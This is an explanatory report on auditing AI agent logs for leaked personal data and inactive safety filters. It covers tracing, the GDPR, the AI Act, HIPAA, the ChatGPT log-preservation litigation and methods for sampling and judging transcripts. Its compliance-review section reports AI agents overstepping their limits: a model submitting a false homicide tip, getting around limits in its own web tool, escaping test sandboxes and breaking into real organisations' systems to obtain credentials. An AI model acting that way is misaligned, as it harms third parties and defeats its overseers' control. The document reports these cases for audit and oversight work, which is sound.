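# Auditing AI agent logs for leaked personal data and inactive safety guardrails

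## What is in an agent's log, and what can an audit of it establish?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It can query a database, send an email or operate a browser, then use the result to choose its next step. Organisations that run agents usually keep logs of these steps. Auditors use the logs to reconstruct what an agent did and compare it with the rules that applied. They can look for failures such as personal data reaching someone who should not have received it, or safety filters not running when they should have.

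*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the need for an audit arises. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Someone has to find out what happened, whether it broke the company's policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper argues that most deployed systems don't record enough detail to answer these questions with confidence.

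### What one run leaves behind

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical run into eight stages. A user sends a request. The client, the ordinary software around the model, looks up the available tools and sends the model the request and the tool list. The model may also draw on stored documents or memory. It responds with a plan that names the tools to call, and the client executes those calls and collects the results. The client then assembles a final prompt, gets the model's final response and delivers it to the user. The middle stages can repeat many times.

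The model only writes requests to use tools, and a separate program carries them out. When a model writes that it has sent an email, an auditor therefore has two separate pieces of evidence, the model's statement and the mail server's record, and they may not match.

A run leaves several kinds of record. The transcript is the full, ordered record of the messages, the model's output, the tool calls with their arguments, and the tool results. In an event log, a surrounding system records who did what and when, usually without the content. For example, a mail server might record that the agent's account sent one message to a certain address at 09:14, but not keep the text. Configuration records show the model version, its instructions, the tools it could use, and the filters that applied to each kind of request at the time of the run. These are easy to overlook because they don't describe actions,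 but they are often the only record of what was supposed to happen.

Most tracing software links the records of a run using traces and spans. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, describes a span in *Traces* as the record of one unit of work, with a name, start time, end time and further details. All the spans of one operation share a trace ID. Every span except the topmost also carries its parent's ID, so software can rebuild the tree even when the spans come from different machines.

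An agent's transcript can contain a great deal of text that no person typed and no user saw. OpenAI's *Tracing* guide describes a recorded cycle of work that lasted 1 minute 37 seconds. An agent called an outside tool and handed parts of the task to two subagents, one of which ran a command while the other fetched documents. The trace holds 24 spans, of which 3 are for the agents, 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls. The run used 252,468 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The agents wrote 2,699 of them and read the rest, much of which was probably the same text read again at each step.

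Settings determine whether the log keeps that material. OpenAI's tracing is on by default for new sessions and includes the recorded inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advise against capturing instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. For a tool call, the conventions require the name of the operation and recommend the name of the tool, but the arguments and result are optional. The reasons for these defaults are storage cost, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. The conventions also warn that the message fields probably contain personal data. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and leaving only a reference in the span.

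A trace can be in perfect order and still lack what an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data it returned. In their terms, the log covers the action, but nobody can recover from it what the action was.

### Personal data, secrets and guardrails

The European Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”* defines personal data as "any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living individual". This includes items that point to a person directly, such as a full name, a home address or an identity card number, and items that do so only in combination. A postcode, a date of birth and a Friday appointment at a particular clinic might each fit many people but together fit one. Coded data also counts as long as someone can use it to re-identify the person, so a log that replaces a name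 with "patient 40718" still contains personal data if the clinic can look the number up. A company's general mailbox is not personal data, but the Commission lists IP addresses as personal data, so even an event log without any content may contain it.

The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has nearly the same wording. American sources more often use the term personally identifiable information (PII). NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions of PII, including one that covers information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or together with other information linked to that person. Another explicitly adds linked medical, educational, financial and employment information. A diagnosis illustrates the difference, since it identifies hardly anyone by itself but plainly relates to a patient when it appears beside a name. Negotiations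 over the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, may create pressure to change the European wording. However, White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states want to keep the existing definition.

A secret is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. Agents handle secrets because their tools need them. If an agent includes a key in a tool call's arguments, the key ends up in the transcript, where any reader can copy it. A stolen key can give access to further systems, but its owner can cancel it, which isn't possible with exposed personal data such as a diagnosis.

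A leak happens when personal data or a secret reaches a recipient or a store that the purpose and the rules do not allow. The log is itself a store, so it can be where a leak happens as well as where an auditor finds one.

A guardrail, or safety filter, is a check outside the model that can block, change or flag an input, an output or a tool call. It may be a list of forbidden patterns or a second model that reads the text. A refusal that comes from the model's training does not count as a guardrail, because it involves no separate check that could have been off.

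A guardrail that checks a request can leave a verdict record, which shows the request it checked and the result. Databricks, a data-software company, documents a tracing tool that records guardrail checks on an agent's input and output, including the reasoning and whether each check was triggered. In Microsoft's tracing library, the record includes the guardrail's name, the kind of thing it checked and a decision such as allow or deny. The record should appear directly under the operation the guardrail protects, so an auditor knows where to look.

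### An invented example: the clinic's appointment agent

In this invented example, a clinic runs an agent that handles appointments. The clinic's policy requires an input filter on every incoming request and an output filter on every outgoing email. A patient, Ana Reyes, asks the agent to confirm to her insurer that she has an appointment on Friday. The insurer needs her name, her policy number and the date.

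| Line | Time | Record | Content | Auditor's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | User message | Ana Reyes asks the agent to confirm her Friday appointment to her insurer | Personal data that the task needs |
| 2 | 09:14:02 | Guardrail verdict | Input filter; target: line 1; decision: allow | The input filter examined this request |
| 3 | 09:14:04 | Tool call | find_patient, with the patient's name | A proper step |
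| 4 | 09:14:05 | Tool result | The entire record: address, date of birth, policy number, appointments, diagnosis, medication | Far more than the task needs |
| 5 | 09:14:09 | Tool call | send_email to claims@insurer.example: name, policy number, Friday 10:30, "epilepsy follow-up" | The insurer did not need the diagnosis |
| none | | | No output-filter verdict for the email on line 5 | Clinic policy requires one |
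| 6 | 09:14:10 | Tool result | Message sent | The send succeeded |
| 7 | 09:14:10 | Event log of the mail server | The agent's account sent one message to claims@insurer.example | Confirms the sending; holds no content |
| 8 | 09:14:12 | Model output | The agent tells the patient that the insurer has the confirmation | True, and silent about the diagnosis |

The leak is on line 5. An auditor can point to the words, the recipient and the time, and line 7, a record from a separate system, confirms that the message went out. On line 4, the database returned too much data, but to the clinic's own agent. Whether that breaks a rule depends on facts outside the log, such as who else can read the transcript.

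All this depends on the clinic having chosen to record content. Under OpenTelemetry's default, lines 3 to 5 would contain only tool names and times. A reviewer would learn that the agent looked up a patient and sent an email, both of which are routine for an appointment agent.

### Finding a presence and finding an absence

The gap after line 5 is harder to read. A guardrail is inactive when it should have covered a request and did not apply to it, failed without blocking, or ran without power to block. There are four ways for this to come about:

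- Nobody configured the guardrail on the route, meaning the path that this kind of request takes through the system. The clinic may have attached its output filter to chat replies and forgotten about email.
- A flag or a routing rule switched it off. An engineer may have disabled the filter for a test and never restored it, or a rule may send some users' requests past it.
- It failed open: the filter crashed or timed out, and the system let the email go. A system that fails closed would have held the email back.
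- It ran in log-only mode. The filter examined the email and could record an objection, but had no power to stop it.

Log-only mode is the least likely of these explanations, because a filter in that mode should still have left a verdict in the clinic's log. This one run isn't enough to tell the others apart, so an auditor also needs other runs and the configuration records. If nobody ever configured the filter for email, no email in the clinic's history will have a verdict. If someone switched it off, the verdicts should stop on a certain date. A filter that failed open may have left an error message somewhere.

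The output filter may also have been active, read the email and wrongly approved it, but left no trace because nobody had connected it to the log. According to NVIDIA's documentation for one of its guardrail engines, users need to enable tracing in the settings and configure a tracing provider in their own application. A customer who skips those steps can have a working filter and no record of its checks. Guardrail checks also have no shared name to search for. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in the version of April 2026, list eight standard operations, including chat, retrieval and tool execution, but no guardrail check. Vendors can add their own names. The verdict on line 2 is some evidence that an approval would have been logged, since it proves that the clinic's log can hold verdicts, but logging for the output filter may have a separate switch.

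Ordinary tracing tools have smaller traps of this kind. In OpenAI's traces, a blank token count means the number is unknown, not zero. For tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, the "Result" panel can be empty because the tool's response is in the "Call" panel.

In Nian and colleagues' formalization, checking a machine-checkable rule π against a log L has three possible outcomes, which are comply, violate, or ⊥ (undecidable). Each rule needs certain fields. If even one of those fields is missing from every step that could have supplied it, then π(L) = ⊥, however many events the log contains. They rightly call this "not a deep result", but it limits what the clinic can audit. The rule that no email may leave without the output filter's approval needs a field for the filter's decision. If the log format has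 that field and software must fill it in for every email, an entry of "none" on line 5 establishes a violation. If the format has no such field, the same run is undecidable under this rule, and so is every other run the clinic has logged.

They acknowledge that their own measure of how much of a run the log covers has a related weakness. By itself, it cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred but wasn't recorded. They leave this as an open problem, though markers that software writes at the start and end of each phase might resolve it.

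The two audits therefore need different evidence. A single log line containing a diagnosis is enough to establish a leak, provided the line is genuine. A guardrail audit has to rely on a missing entry. The gap after line 5 is weak evidence until the auditor knows that the filter should have covered this email and would have left a verdict if it had run.

A verdict record is direct evidence that a filter examined a particular request. A finding that no data leaked is harder to support, because it depends on what content the log holds and how thoroughly it was searched, and every search method misses some cases.

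The leak and the inactive guardrail are separate findings, because either could have occurred without the other. If the model had left the diagnosis out of its email, the log would have had the same gap after line 5, but no data would have leaked. The diagnosis could also have leaked with the guardrail active, if the filter had run and classified "epilepsy follow-up" as a harmless appointment type. An auditor who stopped at line 5 might have the clinic correct the agent's emails without checking the filter, which could still be off when the next patient writes in.

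## Which laws require agent logs to be kept, and which limit what they may hold?

Three laws set the main legal duties that apply to agent logs. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (2016), limits what personal data an organisation may hold and for how long. In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires healthcare organisations to record activity in their computer systems and review the records.

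The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

| Law | Who is bound | What they must record | For how long | Must anyone read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and to monitoring | At least six months | No explicit duty to read logs, but providers must analyse how the system performs in use |
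| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The logs that the system generates | At least six months | No explicit duty to read logs, but deployers must monitor the system |
| GDPR | Controllers and processors | Their processing activities and, for controllers, any breach; no general duty to log system events | Personal data no longer than its purpose requires | No explicit duty to read logs, but they must test their security measures regularly |
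| HIPAA Security Rule | Health plans, most healthcare providers, clearinghouses and their contractors | Activity in systems that hold electronic health information | No period for logs; six years for required documentation | Yes, regularly |

### The AI Act: a duty to keep, from December 2027

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) lists three purposes the recording must serve: helping to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting deployers monitor the system in operation.

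The article lists specific fields only for certain biometric identification systems. For other systems, the provider must decide which events are relevant. An agent that screens job applicants could arguably meet the wording with a log of tool names and times, but the Act also requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator might therefore want more detail. Guardrail verdicts seem to fit the first purpose well, since a filter that stops running can create a risk.

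Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. Who holds an agent's logs depends on who hosts the agent. The provider must also tell the deployer how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and give authorities access to them on request, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act*.

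A deployer could satisfy Article 26(6) by storing logs for six months without ever opening them. Doing only that would be less likely to satisfy Article 26(5), which requires deployers to monitor the system's operation. The Act does not specify whether monitoring means reading transcripts, sampling them or watching a dashboard.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates must comply from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A grace period in Article 111(2) also covers systems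 already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Until those dates, a missing log in a high-risk system does not breach Article 12, though it may well breach another law or a contract.

### The GDPR: a duty to limit, and to be able to prove it

The GDPR already applies to any agent log that contains personal data. Article 5 requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also bars organisations from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. It sets no number of days, so the controller must choose a period and be able to justify it. People can also ask for erasure under Article 17, for example when the controller no longer needs their data.

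Other parts of the regulation give organisations reasons to keep records. The controller must be able to show that it complies. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including a process for regularly testing whether the security measures work. If an organisation relies on an output filter to stop its agent from emailing diagnoses, that filter is arguably one of those measures, so checking that it still runs is close to a legal duty. This is hard to do without logs.

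Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. The proposed Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Omnibus, would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require controllers to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

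An organisation that deletes transcripts after a week may be unable to show what its agent did, while one that keeps them all for years builds up a second copy of its customer database, often with weaker protection than the first. The AI Act and the GDPR don't fully resolve this conflict, because each makes an exception for the other. Article 19 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that EU or national law obliges the controller to keep.

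Storing events separately from content removes much of the conflict. Article 12 of the AI Act requires events to be logged, and an event log without content can usually be kept for six months with little effect on anyone's privacy. The messages and tool results can go in a separate store that fewer people can read and that is deleted sooner, much as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data. However, an auditor who arrives after the content is deleted can no longer see what the agent disclosed.

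### HIPAA: a duty to look

The HIPAA Security Rule is the most explicit of the three about reviewing logs. Its audit-controls standard calls for mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. A separate provision requires procedures for regularly reviewing records such as audit logs and access reports. The rule doesn't define "regularly" or list the fields a log must contain.

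The rule also sets no retention period for the logs. Its six-year period applies to policies and to written records of actions that the rule requires an organisation to document. That probably includes a note that someone reviewed the March logs, but it is less clear whether it includes the logs themselves.

HIPAA also gives organisations a reason to review their logs. Under its breach notification rule, the deadline for notification runs from the day the organisation knew of the breach or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. A leak that is plainly visible in a log may therefore count as discovered even if nobody has read the log.

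### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

The best-known conflict between keeping logs and deleting them involves ordinary ChatGPT conversations rather than agent runs, but the legal problem is the same. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its journalism in AI products. A dozen similar cases were later combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). One disputed question is how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, and much of the evidence is in users' chats.

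In January 2025 the news organisations asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting such chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep them all, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had still not said whether it would keep any of this data without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) then required the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

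For European users, the order conflicted with the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is grounds for holding personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law, so a New York court's order isn't enough by itself. OpenAI would have needed other grounds, such as a legitimate interest in defending itself.

OpenAI and the news outlets agreed in October 2025 to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats, with effect from 26 September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it already held, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It therefore still had to keep chats that American users had deleted that summer.

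By then the parties were fighting over who could read the logs. The news organisations had first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. They wanted all 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search them by keyword and hand over only the conversations that concerned the plaintiffs' articles.

OpenAI (2025) objected to the order that followed, citing the plaintiffs' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. The rest would include conversations in which people drafted intimate letters or asked about their immigration status. OpenAI also argued that removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

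The news organisations replied that their experts needed the data to measure how often users ask ChatGPT about news, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Only their lawyers and experts would see it, under a protective order. Privacy lawyers told Bloomberg Law that this left almost no risk of re-identification. The news organisations also had good reason to distrust search terms. A search for a newspaper's name misses chats that reproduce an article without naming the paper, and estimating how many it misses requires looking at some of the chats it left out.

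Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. Stein affirmed that decision on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

OpenAI had delivered a version in December, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang said this came to more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable", according to the July sanctions motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026). OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. Heavy redaction protects users, but it can also remove the information a reviewer needs.

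In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) notes that these logs predate OpenAI's introduction of a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. Later logs show what users received with the filter in place, so they are weaker evidence of what the model would have produced without it.

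In their sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, continuing to delete after the May 2025 order, and hiding its ability to search them. OpenAI itself says that compressed conversations can be searched only by limited details such as the date. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals no longer existed, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence* reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". OpenAI and Microsoft both filed oppositions in August.

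The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. The News Plaintiffs contend that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web, which would make the sample a poor guide to how often ChatGPT draws on their work. OpenAI was still relying on the sample in October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a filing in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample, or about one in 830,000 conversations. As of mid-November 2026, Stein had not decided whether training on the articles was fair use.

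The case matters to organisations that run agents because it shows that a lawsuit can interrupt a deletion schedule. In the United States, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must suspend routine deletion of relevant records. An organisation may therefore have to keep agent logs as evidence, even if it could properly have deleted them a month earlier.

### What the clinic must keep, delete and report

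The clinic's agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because it doesn't decide who is entitled to care or how urgently a patient needs it. If it isn't high-risk, the six-month minimum for keeping logs would not apply to it, even after December 2027.

If the clinic is in the EU, the GDPR governs its log. The clinic has good reason to keep the filter verdicts, the configuration records and the mail server's event log for a fairly long time, because they help it show that its safeguards ran and, unless a verdict quotes the email it examined, they hold little personal data. Keeping the patient record on line 4 is much harder to justify, because the task needed little of it and the clinic already holds all of it in its patient database. The clinic should delete that copy on a short schedule and stop the database from returning the whole record.

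Finding the leak on line 5 changes the schedule for this run. The clinic must document the breach, its effects and how the clinic responded, so it should set aside the lines that prove what was leaked. If Ana Reyes asks for erasure, the clinic can refuse to erase whatever it needs to defend against a legal claim, but it can't use her claim to justify keeping other patients' transcripts.

If a reviewer confirms on Monday at 10:00 that the diagnosis went to the insurer, the clinic has until Thursday at 10:00 to notify the authority, unless it can show that the disclosure is unlikely to put the patient at risk. It can send a first report and add details later. Health data has special protection under the GDPR, so the clinic would need a strong reason not to notify the authority.

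HIPAA would require an American clinic to record activity in the system and review it regularly, regardless of how the AI Act classifies the system. HIPAA also generally limits disclosures to an insurer to the minimum necessary, and it presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. In that assessment, the insurer's own duties under HIPAA would count in the clinic's favour. If the presumption stands, the clinic must tell Ana Reyes without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects fewer than 500 people, the clinic can wait until after the end of the year to report it to the federal health department.

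## How is a compliance review of agent transcripts carried out?

A compliance review checks a defined set of agent transcripts against written rules. The reviewers write down what would count as a violation, list the routes by which requests reach the model, and decide which transcripts to examine. They search those transcripts, usually with pattern matching and a judge model, which is a language model instructed to flag transcripts that meet a written criterion. People read the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers then trace the causes of any violations, report their findings, and test again after the fixes.

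Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published accounts of several such reviews in 2026. The reviews mostly covered test runs rather than customers' conversations, but the accounts give figures for many of the steps and show where a review can go wrong.

### Writing criteria that a reader can apply

If the clinic's policy says that its agent must protect patients' privacy, two reviewers could disagree about whether the email about Ana Reyes broke that rule. A testable version would flag any run in which the agent sends a diagnosis, a medication or a date of birth to an outside address, unless the patient asked it to send that item. The reviewer would then compare the patient's request with the text of the email. If the log doesn't contain that text, the reviewer should record the run as undecidable rather than as a pass.

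The clinic's other rule is that every outgoing email needs a verdict from the output filter. This rule gets its own criterion, which an ordinary program can check. Reviewers usually try their criteria on a few dozen transcripts first and add rulings on borderline cases. If they change a criterion during the main review, they have to recheck the transcripts they have already judged.

Checking a transcript only against the agent's own instructions may not be enough. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented example tasks for randomly selected webpages and performed them. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police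 a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A judge model that checked the run only against those instructions might have passed it. A criterion about sending false statements to real organisations would have covered the tip.

Philadelphia police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

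The tip is an example of one of four kinds of behaviour described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the cases during a review that began in July.

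### Deciding which transcripts to examine

Requests can reach the same model through a website's chat window, a mobile app, a nightly batch job, a developer's test account, a contractor's tools or another agent that runs it as a subagent. Each route may have its own log store and filter settings, so a review of only the chat window's logs can miss leaked data or inactive filters in the batch job.

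Reviewers can check their list of routes against a record kept by someone else, such as the model provider's bill. If the bill shows 41,200 runs in March and the log stores hold 40,000, the reviewers should account for the other 1,200 before drawing a sample. They then set the review period and define the population, which is the full set of transcripts their conclusions will cover. They should include runs that crashed or timed out, since filters may fail in the same circumstances.

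Anthropic's first review shows what can happen when the population is incomplete. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. It stopped all such tests that day, and by 24 July it had identified three incidents.

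In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, it obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

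The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so it excluded Anthropic's other tests and all customer conversations. The three incidents involved six of those runs, because four runs attacked the same organisation.

Anthropic used an AI agent to search this material quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that it had noticed these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. A better judge model would not have found this incident in July, because its transcript was not in the set under review.

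Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, subagent logs, and runs from its model training environments.

### Choosing between a full scan and a sample

Reviewers can examine every transcript, or examine a sample and use the results to estimate what the rest contain. Pattern searches are usually cheap enough to run on every transcript, but a judge model costs money for each one, and human readers cost much more.

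Suppose reviewers read n transcripts chosen at random and find no violations. If a share p of the population contains a violation, the chance of drawing n clean transcripts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean transcripts, the bound is 1%, which would mean 10,000 violations in a population of 1,000,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 clean transcripts.

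This calculation assumes that the readers recognise every violation they read. If they catch only 80%, the bound for 300 clean transcripts rises to about 1.25%. The calculation also assumes that the transcripts were chosen at random. The 300 most recent transcripts would not show whether someone had switched a filter off in the spring and restored it in the summer.

Reviewers can often learn more from the same amount of reading with a stratified sample, in which they divide the runs into groups and sample each one separately. If the clinic's agent ran 40,000 times in a quarter and emailed an outside address in 2,000 of those runs, a simple random sample of 300 would contain about 15 email runs. Even if all 15 were clean, the violation rate among email runs could still be as high as 18%. If the reviewers instead drew all 300 from the email runs and found no violations, that rate could only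 be as high as about 1%, or 20 runs. They would still need some transcripts from the other 38,000 runs, in case the agent was leaking data in a way they hadn't considered.

Very rare events are hard to catch with a random sample of practical size. The six runs in Anthropic's first three incidents were about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that before the incidents, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts after the evaluations ended.

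### Searching with patterns and a judge model

Most large reviews have two stages. A program first searches the transcripts for patterns that a violation would probably contain, such as an outside email address or text formatted like an access key. A judge model then reads the transcripts that match.

Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts in stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That result doesn't rule out lesser violations. The false police tip may be one, since Anthropic considers the actions in its October report much less severe than the break-ins.

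About 472 million transcripts never reached the judge, so the scan's recall (the share of true cases it flags) depends on both stages. If the patterns match 95% of true cases and the judge recognises 90% of those, the scan finds 85.5%. Personal data detectors, a common first stage in privacy reviews, also miss cases.

The judge needs the written criterion, the borderline rulings and enough of the transcript to apply them. It should cite the lines that support its answer so that a person can check them quickly, and it should have the option of answering that the log is insufficient. Long runs are harder to review, and one run in Anthropic's incidents contained nearly 1,900 actions. If software splits such a transcript, a patient's request and the email that went beyond it may end up in different pieces, and neither piece will look wrong on its own.

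Reviewers can use existing tools instead of building their own. With Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, a user describes a behaviour in ordinary language and refines the description into a rubric. A language model applies the rubric to each transcript and cites the passages behind its answers. Docent can also group similar results. Inspect Scout is an open-source package designed to work with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. Its users write scanners, small programs that either search a transcript for a pattern or ask a language model a question about it. They can also check a scanner's answers against transcripts that people have already labelled. Both tools examine only the transcripts that a user loads, so any route the user forgot goes unchecked.

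### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts contain a violation, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate will correctly flag about 90 transcripts and wrongly flag about 5,000 clean ones.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 |
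| Not flagged | 10 | about 994,900 | about 994,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 5,090 transcripts, of which 90 are true cases, a precision of 1.8%. Reading all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take about 424 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

A second judge can reduce the number of transcripts left to read. Suppose it also has 90% recall and wrongly keeps 5% of the clean transcripts it receives. About 330 transcripts would remain, of which 81 would contain real violations, so precision would rise to roughly 24%, but the second judge would miss nine more violations. This calculation assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they are versions of the same model or work from the same instructions.

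An unconfirmed flag is therefore weak evidence that a particular run leaked data. A company that published "5,090 suspected leaks" from this search would overstate the true number about fiftyfold. Stopping after the first hundred false alarms would also be a mistake, since a random hundred flags would contain only about two real cases.

### Measuring what the judge misses

The ten violations that the judge missed are among almost 995,000 unflagged transcripts. A reviewer who reads 300 of these at random has about a 0.3% chance of finding at least one violation. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to read roughly 300,000.

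A random sample of unflagged transcripts is still useful because it can expose common failures, such as a judge that misses violations whenever the conversation is in Spanish. But if 300 unflagged transcripts are all clean, the bound of 3/n still allows for nearly 10,000 missed violations, so the sample can't show that recall is high.

Reviewers can measure recall more directly by planting violations. They insert violations of known kinds into copies of ordinary transcripts and mix these into the material that the judge will search. If the judge flags 90 out of 100 planted cases, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94%. If it flags 18 out of 20, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The planted cases should also go through the pattern search, or the test will measure only the second stage. The reviewers must remove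 them before counting real violations.

The estimate applies only to violations that resemble the planted ones. A list of card numbers is easy to insert into a transcript, and a judge will probably find it. The clinic's leak was two words, "epilepsy follow-up", in an otherwise proper email. Reviewers can make the test more realistic by modeling the planted violations on past incidents and asking someone who didn't write the judge's instructions to design them.

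Known incidents can serve the same purpose, but there are rarely enough of them. Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents. Even if those four were a random sample of serious incidents, that result would be compatible with a recall as low as 47%. They were not a random sample, since Anthropic already knew about them when it began the scan.

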